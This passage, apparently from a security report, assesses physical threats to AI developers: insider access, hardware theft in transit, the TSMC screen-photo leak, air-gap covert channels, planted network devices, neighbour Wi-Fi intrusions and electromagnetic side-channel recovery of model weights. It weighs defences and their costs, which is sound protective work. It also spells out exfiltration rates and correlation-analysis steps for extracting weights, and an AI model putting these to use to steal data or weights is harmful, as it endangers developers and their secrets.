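Both Alfozan and Ding were engineers, but some of the people with the widest physical access are cleaners, guards, maintenance technicians and contractors who don't work on the code. They are often employed by outside firms, which recruit and vet them, so the AI company may know little more than their names.

A cleaner enters executive rooms when they are empty and has a good reason to reach behind a television. If a cleaner had planted a recorder like the one at OpenAI, the badge log and corridor footage would have shown an ordinary evening's work. The thieves who posed as janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank relied on the same cover. Guards pose a different problem because they patrol alone at night, may hold keys to every room, and often monitor the cameras.

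Data centre technicians routinely open servers and remove failed parts, including drives. Recording the serial number of every part that enters and leaves will reveal a missing drive, but not one that somebody copied and put back. Contractors who come for a day can have an escort, though an escort who knows nothing about servers may not recognise tampering. The company can also formally vet all these workers, at a level that depends on what they can access.

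The AI industry's most visible losses to physical crime in 2026 have happened outside its buildings. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, summarises an NBC investigation that put losses of equipment in transit at more than $100 million since June. NBC counted about two dozen such thefts in the United States since the previous year. In one, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a data centre campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. The trailer was found in a lot a few days later, missing $13 million worth of equipment. In another, a $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared after thieves rammed its escort and someone tampered with its GPS tracker.

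*Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a different total, $150 million, and attributes the thefts to organised criminals. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the losses in the hundreds of millions and adds that thieves hack accounts and send hardware to China. The NBC figure is the most useful of the three because it covers a stated period and comes with individual cases, but it too is an estimate by investigators and people in the industry.

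None of these reports identifies an insider, but the thieves knew which trucks to attack, and in at least two cases they were ready for an escort. They could have gotten that information from hacked accounts, a dispatcher or a warehouse worker.

New servers on their way to a building site contain no model weights, so these thefts cost developers money and delay their work but reveal no secrets. However, an attacker who can take a trailer for a few days could alter the equipment and then let the delivery continue, and the buyer would install the altered machines inside its own guarded site. A shipment that arrives late but complete may therefore deserve a closer inspection than a relieved owner is inclined to give it.

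## What a personal phone can carry out: the TSMC case and the air-gap experiments

Almost every employee carries a phone past the guards each day, and each phone contains a camera, a microphone and a radio receiver. Thieves have already used phone cameras in a major theft of industrial secrets at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple. Spyware can switch on a phone's microphone without the owner noticing. A phone can also pick up hidden signals from a computer that is not on any network, although so far the evidence for this comes from laboratories.

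### Photographs of TSMC's screens

Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose Japanese parent sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), he began asking former colleagues for secrets of TSMC's advanced 2-nanometre manufacturing process in the second half of 2023 and continued for about two years. Prosecutors said the information helped Tokyo Electron evaluate and improve its etching machines, which it hoped TSMC would use for that process.

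The colleagues opened internal files on their work laptops and Chen Li-ming photographed the screens with his phone, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, describes them meeting in restaurants and private homes and logging in to TSMC's database from there. A ban on phones inside TSMC's buildings would not have prevented these photographs, because both the phone and the screens were outside.

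Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database. Between May 2024 and June 2025, he used a colleague's password without the colleague's knowledge to log in, photographed confidential material and sent it to Chen Li-ming. In a March 2026 detention ruling, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院 (2026)) noted that he admitted copying and sending the material but denied violating the National Security Act.

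Estimates of the number of photographs differ widely. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (章, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese law journal, cites press reports of more than 400, and there were rumours of thousands. *台媒曝台积电“内鬼案”最新进展* (徐) relays a Taiwanese newspaper's report that prosecutors said in August 2025 that the devices they had seized contained a little over ten. The prosecutors' figure is the best sourced but probably too low. They gave it before they charged Chen Wei-chieh and found more TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage, and the court noted that Chen Li-ming had deleted chat messages.

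*3 TSMC employees indicted on trade secret theft charges* (Hsieh, Chang and Wu, 2025) reports that TSMC noticed unusual activity, investigated and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025. The company has never disclosed what it noticed. According to the press accounts that 章 collects, TSMC's system records who opens which file, from where, on what device and for how long. While still at TSMC, Chen Li-ming allegedly kept each session to about three minutes because a longer one would have set off an alarm. Later, software reportedly detected someone clicking through pages at suspiciously regular intervals.

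This is plausible, because a person photographing a document turns the pages more evenly than a person reading it. But the same press reports said investigators caught Chen Li-ming in the act at a Starbucks, and prosecutors contradicted this, saying they had picked up the suspects at home. Whatever the alarm was, it came late, since the photography had begun in August 2023, almost two years before TSMC's complaint.

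On 27 April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, and the engineers Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping to three and two years respectively. It also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million, about US$4.8 million. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the court suspended the fine for three years and that the sum consists of NT$100 million in compensation to TSMC and NT$50 million for the treasury. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Wu and Ko had not appealed.

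*Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Lai and Chan, 2026) reports that the judge thought Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to do better at his job. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own investigation had found the company to be involved as an organisation. Prosecutors said Chen Li-ming had paid Wu and Ko nothing and had relied on old friendships. They checked Wu's finances after rumours that he had bought two flats, and found nothing unusual. Employers who screen staff for debts or sudden wealth would therefore have found little in this case.

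An AI developer's research is as easy to photograph as TSMC's. One picture of a screen captures about a page, so a dozen pictures could hold a complete training method. A 256-bit encryption key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal and fits on one line. Model weights, however, would take far too long to photograph as text. At 3,000 characters per picture, a terabyte in hexadecimal would take about 670 million pictures, or 21 years at one per second. Software that displayed the data as machine-readable codes could speed this up greatly, but someone would first have to get it running on a machine that holds the weights.

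### The microphone

A phone on a meeting-room table can do the same job as the recorder that OpenAI found behind a television, and nobody has to hide it. Its owner may not know it is recording, because spyware such as Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, can turn on its microphone and camera. In *A deep dive into an NSO zero-click iMessage exploit*, Beer and Groß (2021) analyzed a version of Pegasus that infected iPhones through a message the owner did not have to open. Apple has fixed that vulnerability, but governments keep paying for new ones. Such tools are expensive, so states are more likely to use them than ordinary criminals are.

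A phone's microphone can also pick up typing. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023), in *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*, put a phone next to a laptop and trained a model to identify keys by sound. It identified 95 per cent of keystrokes correctly. If errors are independent, it would get a 12-character password right about 54 per cent of the time (0.95^12), and an attacker could also try passwords similar to the model's guess. However, the researchers trained the model on labelled recordings of keystrokes from the same laptop, and a real attacker would have to obtain such recordings first.

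### Signals from an isolated computer

Malicious software on an air-gapped computer can read secrets but has no network to send them over. It can instead try to create a covert channel by varying something physical about the machine, such as its sound or radio emissions, in a pattern that a nearby receiver can decode.

Much of the published work is by Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel and his colleagues. In *RAMBO* (2024), Guri made a computer's memory give off radio signals, and in *SmartAttack* (2025) he sent data from a computer's loudspeaker to a smartwatch in tones too high for most adults to hear. He also used a power supply's radio emissions in *COVID-bit* (2022) and power supply sounds in *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020). With colleagues, he used a monitor cable in *AirHopper* (2014), fan noise in *Fansmitter* (2016) and a processor's magnetic field in *MAGNETO* (2018).

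All seven experiments assume that the attacker already has software running on the isolated computer and controls the receiver. The table lists each experiment's main additional requirement. The highest rate is usually not achieved at the longest range. RAMBO, for example, reached 1,000 bits per second at up to 3 metres but needed a lower rate to reach 7 metres.

| Experiment | Carrier | Receiver | Longest range | Highest rate (bits per second) | Further requirement |
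|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | Radio waves from memory | Software-controlled radio | 7 m | 1,000 | A dedicated receiver and antenna |
| COVID-bit | Low-frequency radio waves from the power supply | Phone or laptop | 2 m | 1,000 | A small antenna plugged into the receiver |
| AirHopper | FM radio waves from a monitor cable | Phone | 7 m | 480 | A phone with a working FM radio |
| SmartAttack | Ultrasound | Smartwatch | Over 6 m | 50 | A loudspeaker on the computer |
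| POWER-SUPPLaY | Sound from the power supply | Phone | 5 m | 50 | A room quiet enough to hear it |
| MAGNETO | Magnetic field of the processor | Phone | 12.5 cm | 5 | A phone almost touching the computer |
| Fansmitter | Fan noise | Phone | 8 m | 0.25 | Fans whose speed software can change |

An unmodified phone cannot receive the two fastest channels. RAMBO needs a separate radio, and COVID-bit needs an external antenna that would be noticeable on a phone. AirHopper works on fewer phones now, because many recent ones have no usable FM receiver. For an ordinary phone or watch, 50 bits per second is therefore a more realistic figure than 1,000.

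### What fits through a slow channel

Even at 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte of model weights would take

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 billion seconds,

or about 254 years. Shrinking the weights to a tenth of their size still leaves 25 years. A thief could in theory use a thousand infected servers at once and finish in about three months, but would need about a thousand receivers within a few metres of the servers, and the signals would interfere with one another.

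A 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second at the same rate and five seconds at SmartAttack's 50 bits per second. RAMBO got 2 to 4 per cent of bits wrong at its highest speed. If 3 per cent are wrong and the errors are independent, a key arrives intact only about once in 2,400 attempts. If the software sends every bit five times and the receiver takes the majority value, about 94 per cent of keys arrive intact and each transfer still takes only 1.3 seconds.

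A watch that spends an eight-hour working day near an infected computer could receive 180 kilobytes of text at 50 bits per second, or about 60 pages. At 1,000 bits per second, it could receive about 1,200 pages. This is enough for passwords, research notes, a good deal of source code and selected conversations with users.

So the receiver in a phone threatens keys and algorithmic secrets, but it threatens the weights only if the thief already has an encrypted copy of them. A phone plugged in as a storage drive, or as a modem connecting the computer to the mobile network, could carry out the weights themselves. At 100 megabits per second, the modem could send a terabyte in about 22 hours. Closing USB ports and removing wireless hardware is therefore more urgent for protecting weights than defending against ultrasound.

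### Why this may be harder outside the laboratory

An attacker must first infect the isolated computer, which is a serious obstacle. An attacker who does this with a USB drive can often get the data out on one too, and all 17 families of air-gap malware that ESET counted relied on USB drives. Covert channels would be most useful to an attacker who has infected a machine once, perhaps before delivery, and has nobody inside willing to carry the data out. An honest employee with an infected phone could then carry it out without knowing.

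The software also has to be able to read the secret. If a key never leaves a specialised security chip, software on the main processor may be able to use the key but not copy it, so it cannot transmit the key.

Data halls are also poor places for a phone to pick up signals from a machine. The fans are loud enough that staff often wear ear protection, and servers rarely have loudspeakers. Thousands of similar memory chips give off radio waves at similar frequencies, and metal racks block some of those waves. Technicians do not usually spend all day beside one machine.

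Noise slows a channel down but does not necessarily close it. Information theory gives the highest rate at which data can cross a noisy channel without errors:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

*C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S/N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With a band of 1,000 hertz and a signal a hundred times weaker than the noise, the limit is about 14 bits per second. At that rate, a key would take 18 seconds to send. Real equipment is slower than this limit, and a signal in a data hall may be far weaker than a hundredth of the noise, so we can't tell from the formula whether an attack would work there.

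None of these seven experiments took place in an AI cluster, and nobody seems to have published one that did. Most used ordinary computers with the receiver a few metres away. The results apply better to a quiet room with an isolated workstation, such as one where staff manage encryption keys, than to a hall full of accelerators. An internet-connected office laptop is a less likely target because software on it has faster ways to send data out.

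### Keeping phones away, and what it costs

A developer can ban phones from an area, provide lockers at the door, use detectors to find phones, or allow phones if company software disables the camera and microphone.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on personal devices | Photos, recordings and reception by honest employees' devices | Anyone who hides a phone; screens viewed at home | Harder to reach in an emergency; no phone for login codes or medical devices |
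| Lockers outside the room | The same, with fewer people forgetting the rule | The same; someone may tamper with a phone in the locker | Queues and repeated trips |
| Radio detectors | Phones that are transmitting | Phones in flight mode, which can still film and record | Little, apart from false alarms |
| Metal detectors and searches | Most hidden phones, even when switched off | Very small devices; guards who cooperate | Delays and loss of privacy at every entry |
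| Managed phones | Casual photos and recordings | A second phone; spyware that overrides the controls | The employer's software on a personal phone, or two phones to carry |

A ban on personal phones does the most against spyware, because employees who follow the rules will leave an infected phone outside. It does little against a thief unless somebody checks for phones. Detectors are weak on their own because a thief can turn off the phone's radio, which an honest employee would leave on. A pouch that blocks radio signals does not stop every signal, since MAGNETO's magnetic signal reached a phone inside one, although only from a hand's breadth away.

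Watches, earbuds and fitness bands need the same rules as phones, and people are more likely to forget they have them because they wear them. Some staff depend on a phone to monitor a hearing aid or a glucose sensor. The developer has to approve these devices individually, and guards must be able to recognise each exception.

Phone lockers take up a lot of time when many people use them. If 300 researchers each go in and out four times a day and lose two minutes each time, the company loses 40 hours of work a day, the equivalent of five full-time employees. Researchers will also stay outside to avoid the trouble and hold their conversations in the corridor, where there are no controls. It is therefore better to ban phones from a few rooms that people enter for long stretches, as governments do for their most secret material, than from a whole office, where staff will look for ways around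 the rule.

None of these controls would have stopped Chen Li-ming, who took his photographs outside the building. The only reliable remedy for that is to make the most sensitive files unreadable from home, but staff would then lose their freedom to work remotely. A milder measure is to display the account holder's name faintly across the screen, so that a leaked photograph shows whose account opened the file. This would discourage a colleague who is only doing a friend a favour, but in Chen Wei-chieh's case it would have shown the name of the colleague whose password he had borrowed.

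## Planted devices and shared buildings: a bank, an office Wi-Fi network and the rented server next door

A planted computer can stay in place for months, while a phone usually leaves with its owner. Attackers can also use equipment that is already nearby, such as a computer in the next office or a server in the same data centre, instead of planting their own.

### A small computer behind a cash machine

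In 2024, security staff at an Indonesian bank found a Raspberry Pi, a pocket-sized computer, behind a cash machine. Someone had plugged it into a switch, the box that joins a building's network cables. The security company Group-IB investigated the attack for the bank, and its report *UNC2891* (2025) attributes the attack to a criminal group that has been breaking into banks since at least 2017.

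Companies put firewalls between their network and the internet to filter traffic. The planted computer had a 4G modem, so the attackers controlled it over the mobile phone network without passing through the bank's firewalls. The bank's network automatically gave the device an address, as it would for any new machine.

From there the attackers took over a server that monitored the network and could therefore reach almost every other server in the data centre. They also installed a backdoor, a hidden way back in, on the mail server, which had its own internet connection, so they still had access after the bank unplugged the Raspberry Pi.

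The device first tried to log in to one of the bank's machines on 4 February 2024, and the last login in Group-IB's timeline is from 11 June, 128 days later. The bank's staff found the device, but the backdoors were harder to find. The monitoring server kept trying to connect to the missing Raspberry Pi, yet the usual tools showed no program that could be doing it. Group-IB recorded the server's connections every second for ten minutes and then copied its memory, which contained two backdoors disguised as a standard display program. The attackers were after the server that handles cash withdrawals, but the operation ended before they reached it.

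Group-IB could not work out how the attackers got in this time, partly because the attackers had turned off the device's command history. They may already have known the network. Group-IB had investigated a break-in at the same bank in 2022, found more than 30 compromised systems and traced the first signs back to 2017. A thief new to a building would probably need longer to find the useful servers.

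Group-IB exaggerates when it calls the tactic unprecedented. Schneier on Security's *Banks Attacked through Malicious Hardware Connected to the Local Network* (2018) quotes an earlier investigation of criminals who left cheap laptops and small computers with mobile modems inside banks. Some of these devices appeared on the network as a flash drive or a keyboard.

A device like this could send out model weights if it could reach a server that holds them. Sending one terabyte in 128 days takes an average of 0.7 megabits per second, which an ordinary 4G connection can handle. A limit on the data leaving through the developer's own cables, such as the one RAND suggests, would not apply to this traffic. Monitoring inside the network might still detect the transfer, since a server would have to send a terabyte to an unrecognised machine.

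### The neighbour's Wi-Fi

In early 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine, a Russian military intelligence group got into the network of an organisation in Washington, D.C., without sending anyone there. It wanted data on projects related to Ukraine. The security company Volexity investigated and published its findings in November 2024, and Help Net Security's *Faraway Russian hackers breached US organization via Wi-Fi* (2024) summarises them.

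The attackers tried likely passwords on the organisation's public websites until they had working logins. They could not use these over the internet because the websites also required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The office Wi-Fi required only a username and password, but the attackers were thousands of miles away. So they broke into a nearby organisation, found a computer with both a wired network connection and a Wi-Fi adapter, and used it to join the target's Wi-Fi with the stolen logins. They had also reached the neighbour's Wi-Fi from a third organisation nearby.

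About a month after Volexity's clean-up, the attackers came back through the guest Wi-Fi. TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) explains that one machine was connected to both the guest Wi-Fi and the wired network, which the organisation had believed were completely separate. One of the accounts the attackers knew also still had its old password.

Volexity identified the group only in 2024, after Microsoft described a hacking tool whose file names and folders matched those from the break-in. The attribution therefore depends on Microsoft being right that nobody else uses the tool. MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from February 2022 to November 2024. The end date is misleading because it is the month Volexity published. The investigation took place in 2022.

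The same intelligence service used to send people to hack Wi-Fi networks in person. In 2018, according to TechSpot, officials caught Russian spies in The Hague whose car boot held equipment for hacking the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Working through a neighbour's computer takes longer to set up but avoids the risk of arrest.

Agencies and researchers have since found that attackers can use nearby equipment in other ways, and that Wi-Fi users are less well separated from each other than many companies assume. CISA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), a joint warning from the US cybersecurity agency and its allies, describes the same group sending its traffic through hacked small-office devices close to its targets. The attackers did not need to be in radio range. Connections from the same area look less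 suspicious than connections from abroad, which helped the group collect data unnoticed for long periods. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* adds that US authorities warned in April 2026 that the group had taken over small-office routers, including thousands made by TP-Link, to steal passwords.

Many Wi-Fi networks use client isolation, a setting meant to stop users from intercepting each other's traffic. *AirSnitch* (Zhou, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes ways around it. Every router and network the researchers tested was vulnerable to at least one of their attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘AirSnitch’ Attack Shows Wi-Fi Client Isolation Could Be a False Sense* (2026). Bastille (2026), which sells wireless security products, reports that at two universities the researchers used an open guest network to intercept traffic from the protected one. In Volexity's case, the attackers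 got further into the network from the guest Wi-Fi because of one badly connected machine. A company with no such machine may still expose data to people on its guest network, although they can read less of it if websites and programs encrypt their own traffic.

An attacker may not need a stolen password. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root* (2026) describes a flaw that lets anyone within range take full control of affected routers. No fix was available when the article appeared in October. An attacker on another continent might be able to use such a flaw through a hacked computer next door.

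### Renting a place next door

In colocation, several customers keep their equipment in one data centre run by another company. Sara Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that this gives China an easy way to get close to American AI. They note that in 2024 the US government closed a data site in Wyoming because it feared the Chinese owners could spy on nuclear missiles nearby, yet hardly anyone objects when American and Chinese companies rent space in the same buildings elsewhere. A spy could rent space as a customer, then plant a device or tamper with hardware.

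How far the customer would get depends on the building. Some data centres give each customer a locked cage, while others have only locked racks in a shared room. The table shows a typical arrangement.

| Shared part | What a neighbour can usually do | What takes a further step |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Walk past other customers' equipment | Open a locked cage or rack |
| Cable routes | Run cables beside those of other customers | Reach the other cables, tap one and decrypt the data |
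| Power | Draw electricity from the same supply | Measure a neighbour's use precisely, or cut it off |
| Cooling controls | Rely on the same cooling system | Break into the system that controls it |
| Technicians | Bring in their own contractors | Get someone into another customer's cage |

Renting therefore gets a spy past the front door and the guards. Unlike the bank's attackers, the spy does not need to hide a computer, because the building's staff have no reason to ask what a machine in a rented rack does. The rack also comes with power and a network connection. But the spy is still outside the cage, and stealing weights requires picking a lock, bribing a technician or hacking the developer's network. Encryption protects the data on a tapped cable unless the thief also has the key.

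Sabotage may take less access, because an attacker can overheat a neighbour's servers without opening the neighbour's cage. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a US think tank, notes that power, cooling and fire controls come from a small number of suppliers. An attacker who finds a flaw in one supplier's controller could presumably use it in many buildings.

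Nobody has publicly documented a theft of model weights by a neighbouring customer, but such a theft could go unreported, because data centres have no general duty to report intrusions and, according to the American Security Project, seldom do. No US federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes a patchwork of rules on investment, data, exports and supply chains, with no single framework for data centres. Security in a shared building therefore depends largely on the landlord and the lease.

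Shah and Feldman are right that the building matters, but banning Chinese tenants would only partly solve the problem. The attackers in Washington used equipment belonging to neighbours that were presumably honest but had poor security. A spy agency can do the same to an American tenant, or rent through a front company.

### Ports that trust what someone plugs in

Someone who gets past the cage door may not need a password. Computers generally accept a newly connected device's description of itself. If the device identifies itself as a keyboard, the computer accepts its keystrokes without asking for approval, because a user with no other keyboard would have no way to give it. A small device can therefore pose as a keyboard and type commands faster than any person. The commands run with the rights of whoever is logged in, so the attack works best on an unlocked machine.

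An adapter between a computer and its monitor receives everything on the screen, so a tampered one could record research notes or passwords. Many office adapters contain USB and network connections too, and the computer may accept all of them at once. Some fast ports let a device read the computer's memory directly, unless the computer restricts this. An attacker can also attach a device to the memory wiring, but that requires opening the case, whereas an adapter plugs in from outside and few people will notice a strange one in a meeting room full of them.

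Servers and switches also have maintenance ports that let a technician repair a machine when its normal software has failed. Because these ports work without that software, they often bypass its security checks too. Manufacturers have long assumed that anyone at such a port is allowed to be there, which is reasonable in a locked room with one owner but much less so in a shared hall.

### The management network

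The management controller in each server lets a remote technician do much of what they could do standing in front of it, including watching its screen and starting it from a different operating system. A thief with this access could start the server from their own software and copy any unencrypted weights on its drives. They could also change the server's firmware so that they keep their access even if the operating system is reinstalled.

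In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. Anyone who could reach the controller over the network could bypass its login. AMI released a fix the same month, but server makers then had to adapt it to their models, and owners had to install it. In June, the US government added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

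Careful companies don't connect these controllers to the internet, so a remote attacker can't easily exploit such a flaw unless someone has planted a device on the management network. If all the machines on that network can connect to each other, an attacker could use one planted device to try to exploit the flaw on thousands of servers.

IAPS lists management networks among the ways that stolen weights could leave a data centre. These networks are often slower than the main network but can still carry a terabyte within hours. Restarting servers and reading their temperatures takes very little data, so a developer could limit everything leaving the management network to one megabit per second. A terabyte would then take 93 days. A large transfer would also be easier to notice there than among the heavy traffic between accelerators. The limit would not stop a thief who uses the controllers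 only to break in and then sends the weights out another way.

### What would have stopped each attack

Two of the cases in the table happened, and the shared data centre is hypothetical.

| Measure | Bank | Office Wi-Fi | Shared data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device authentication on every port and on Wi-Fi | Probably stopped it | Stopped the first break-in, not the return through guest Wi-Fi | Stops most planted network devices, not cable taps |
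| Blocked ports | Stopped it only if the port was a spare one | No effect | Stops use of spare ports |
| Equipment inventory | Shortened it | Might have prevented the return | Finds devices in the developer's own racks only |
| Dedicated building | No effect | No effect | Removes the neighbours, not the technicians |
| Separated networks, including management | Limited the damage | Prevented the return | Limits the damage |

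Device authentication requires a machine to prove its identity before a network port carries its data, usually with a digital certificate stored on the machine. Group-IB recommends this for bank branches, and it is the most effective defence in the two real cases, because neither an unknown Raspberry Pi nor a neighbour's computer with a stolen password has a certificate. However, old cameras, cash machines and cooling controllers may not support certificates. Companies often identify them by hardware address instead, which another device can copy. An intruder can also insert a device between an approved machine and its port, then use the connection that the approved machine has authenticated. Encrypting the traffic between the machine and the switch makes this much harder.

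Blocking ports is cheaper. Staff can switch off unused network ports in software and cover USB ports, but they have to keep doing it, because somebody will reopen a port for a repair and forget to close it. A USB cover also keeps out a device that needs the port only for power, which may have been true of the recorder at OpenAI.

An inventory works if someone compares it with what is in the building. The bank's intruder was active for 128 days, long enough for four monthly inspections. If each inspection independently had a 50 per cent chance of finding the device, the chance that at least one would find it was about 94 per cent. A list of network connections would also have helped the organisation in Washington by revealing the machine that was on both the guest and the wired network. Automatic checks for active devices on the network are faster than walking round with a list, but they miss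 devices that send no traffic.

A dedicated building is by far the most expensive measure. From SL4 upwards, RAND recommends at least a separate room, which keeps neighbours away from the racks, though the developer may still share power, cooling and technicians with them. A developer that cannot afford its own building can still choose a landlord who escorts visitors, and can fit its own locks and cameras to its cage. It can also keep the servers that hold weights off Wi-Fi, which they don't need, so that a neighbour's hacked laptop can't reach them wirelessly.

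## Reading a model from a chip's radio emissions

An attacker can target an accelerator by placing a probe or an antenna close to it, without plugging anything in. Researchers have used a chip's power draw and radio emissions as a side channel to recover individual model weights. Unlike the covert channels to phones, this attack needs no malicious software on the machine. So far, researchers have recovered parts of models this way, but not every layer of a trained network of realistic depth.

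### Why computation leaks

A chip stores each bit of a number as a high or low voltage. Switching a bit moves a small electric charge, so the chip draws more current when many bits change at once. The changing current gives off an electromagnetic field.

Attackers usually predict this leakage with one of two counts. The Hamming weight of a number is how many of its bits are 1, so 1011 has a Hamming weight of 3. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many bits change when one replaces the other. Replacing 1011 with 1101 changes the two middle bits, so the distance is 2.

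A single bit changes the chip's radio emissions only slightly, and many other circuits switch at the same time. The attacker therefore records the same calculation many times with different inputs and looks for a statistical pattern.

### Guessing one weight

A layer of a neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. The chip does this in steps and keeps a running total:

new total = old total + weight × input

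If the attacker knows the input and the old total, only the weight is unknown. The attacker usually looks for it with correlation analysis, trying every plausible value. For each guess, the attacker calculates what the new total would have been for each input, predicts the leakage and compares the predictions with the measurements.

Suppose the secret weight is 3, the old total is zero, and the leakage follows the Hamming weight (the number of 1 bits) of the new total. The table uses invented measurements with a little noise. For an input of 5 and a guess of 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so the predicted Hamming weight is 4.

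| Input | Measured leakage | Prediction if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with the measurements | | 0.99 | −0.37 | −0.39 |

A correlation of 1 means predictions and measurements rise and fall exactly together, so 3 is the best of these guesses. A guess of 6 would match equally well, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits without changing how many are 1. The attacker can often break such a tie by testing the first two weights together.

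Real measurements are far noisier than these. The number of recordings an attacker needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation. If the right guess correlates at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the attack needs about 10,000 times as many recordings.

Once the attacker has the first weight, they can calculate the next old total and move on to the second weight. Working one weight at a time keeps the job manageable, because a 16-bit weight has about 35,000 plausible values, while two weights have more than a billion combinations.

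### BarraCUDA: weights from a small board

In *BarraCUDA*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. Their target was the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA board for products such as robots and cameras. With a probe near the chip, they made 15 million recordings over ten days and recovered a toy network of two layers with five weights each.

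In an expanded version of the paper, the researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network with millions of parameters, using up to 20 million recordings. On a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano, they needed at most 3 million recordings for 8-bit weights but recovered only 316 parameters from the first layer. In the second layer, each total the chip stored depended on four weights at once, which meant testing about 4.3 billion combinations.

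The attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture, sees its inputs, has a similar board to practise on and can remove the cooling from the chip. The EfficientNet test used random weights rather than trained ones.

Horváth and colleagues reported the leak to NVIDIA in September 2023. NVIDIA rated it low severity and advised users to prevent physical access to their systems. This is reasonable advice for a server in a guarded data center, but it doesn't help a company that sells cameras with its model inside, because buyers have physical access to the cameras.

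### Kraken: a better model of the chip, and a test from a metre away

A GPU runs many threads of calculation in parallel. BarraCUDA predicts the leakage of one thread and treats the others as noise. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp often multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the predicted leakage of all the running totals in a warp that depend on the same weight. Its higher-order attack also combines several moments in one recording when the chip uses that weight.

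They tested this on tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in language models. On a Jetson Orin Nano, they extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network. The paper gives the average number of recordings needed as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another. The best example, which combined three moments, needed about 10,000.

Kraken compares the number of recordings it needed with the millions it says BarraCUDA required. BarraCUDA needed only about 300,000 on average for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, so the like-for-like gain is smaller than that comparison suggests. Kraken did attack harder circuits running at a higher speed. It also relied on inputs chosen so that only one unknown weight affected each total.

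The researchers then used an antenna to record radio emissions from an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model whose weights Meta has published. They placed the antenna 25 centimetres from the chip and then a metre away behind glass. The recordings clearly showed how many tokens the model generated.

The weight test was much narrower. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight and was looking only for the last one, which left 5,106 candidates. They tried this in three of the model's matrices. From a metre away, with 2 million recordings, the attack ranked the correct value first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Of the model's more than a billion weights, it identified one and narrowed two others to a short list. At 25 centimetres without the glass, half as many recordings gave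 better results.

Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting this leakage from a distance is not yet practical. One obstacle is specific to language models, which turn each word in a prompt into a fixed list of numbers. An attacker who chooses the words still can't set most of those numbers to zero to isolate one weight.

Kraken suggests a smaller target, the weights that a company adds when it adapts an open model, since a thief can download the original weights. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, whereas two matrices of 4,096 by 8 together have 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Kraken did not extract any LoRA weights, so this remains a proposal.

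### Words from a pocket-sized computer

To recover a model's outputs, an attacker who has practised on a similar device may need only one recording of each word, not millions. In October 2026, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues used a probe to test this on a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*).

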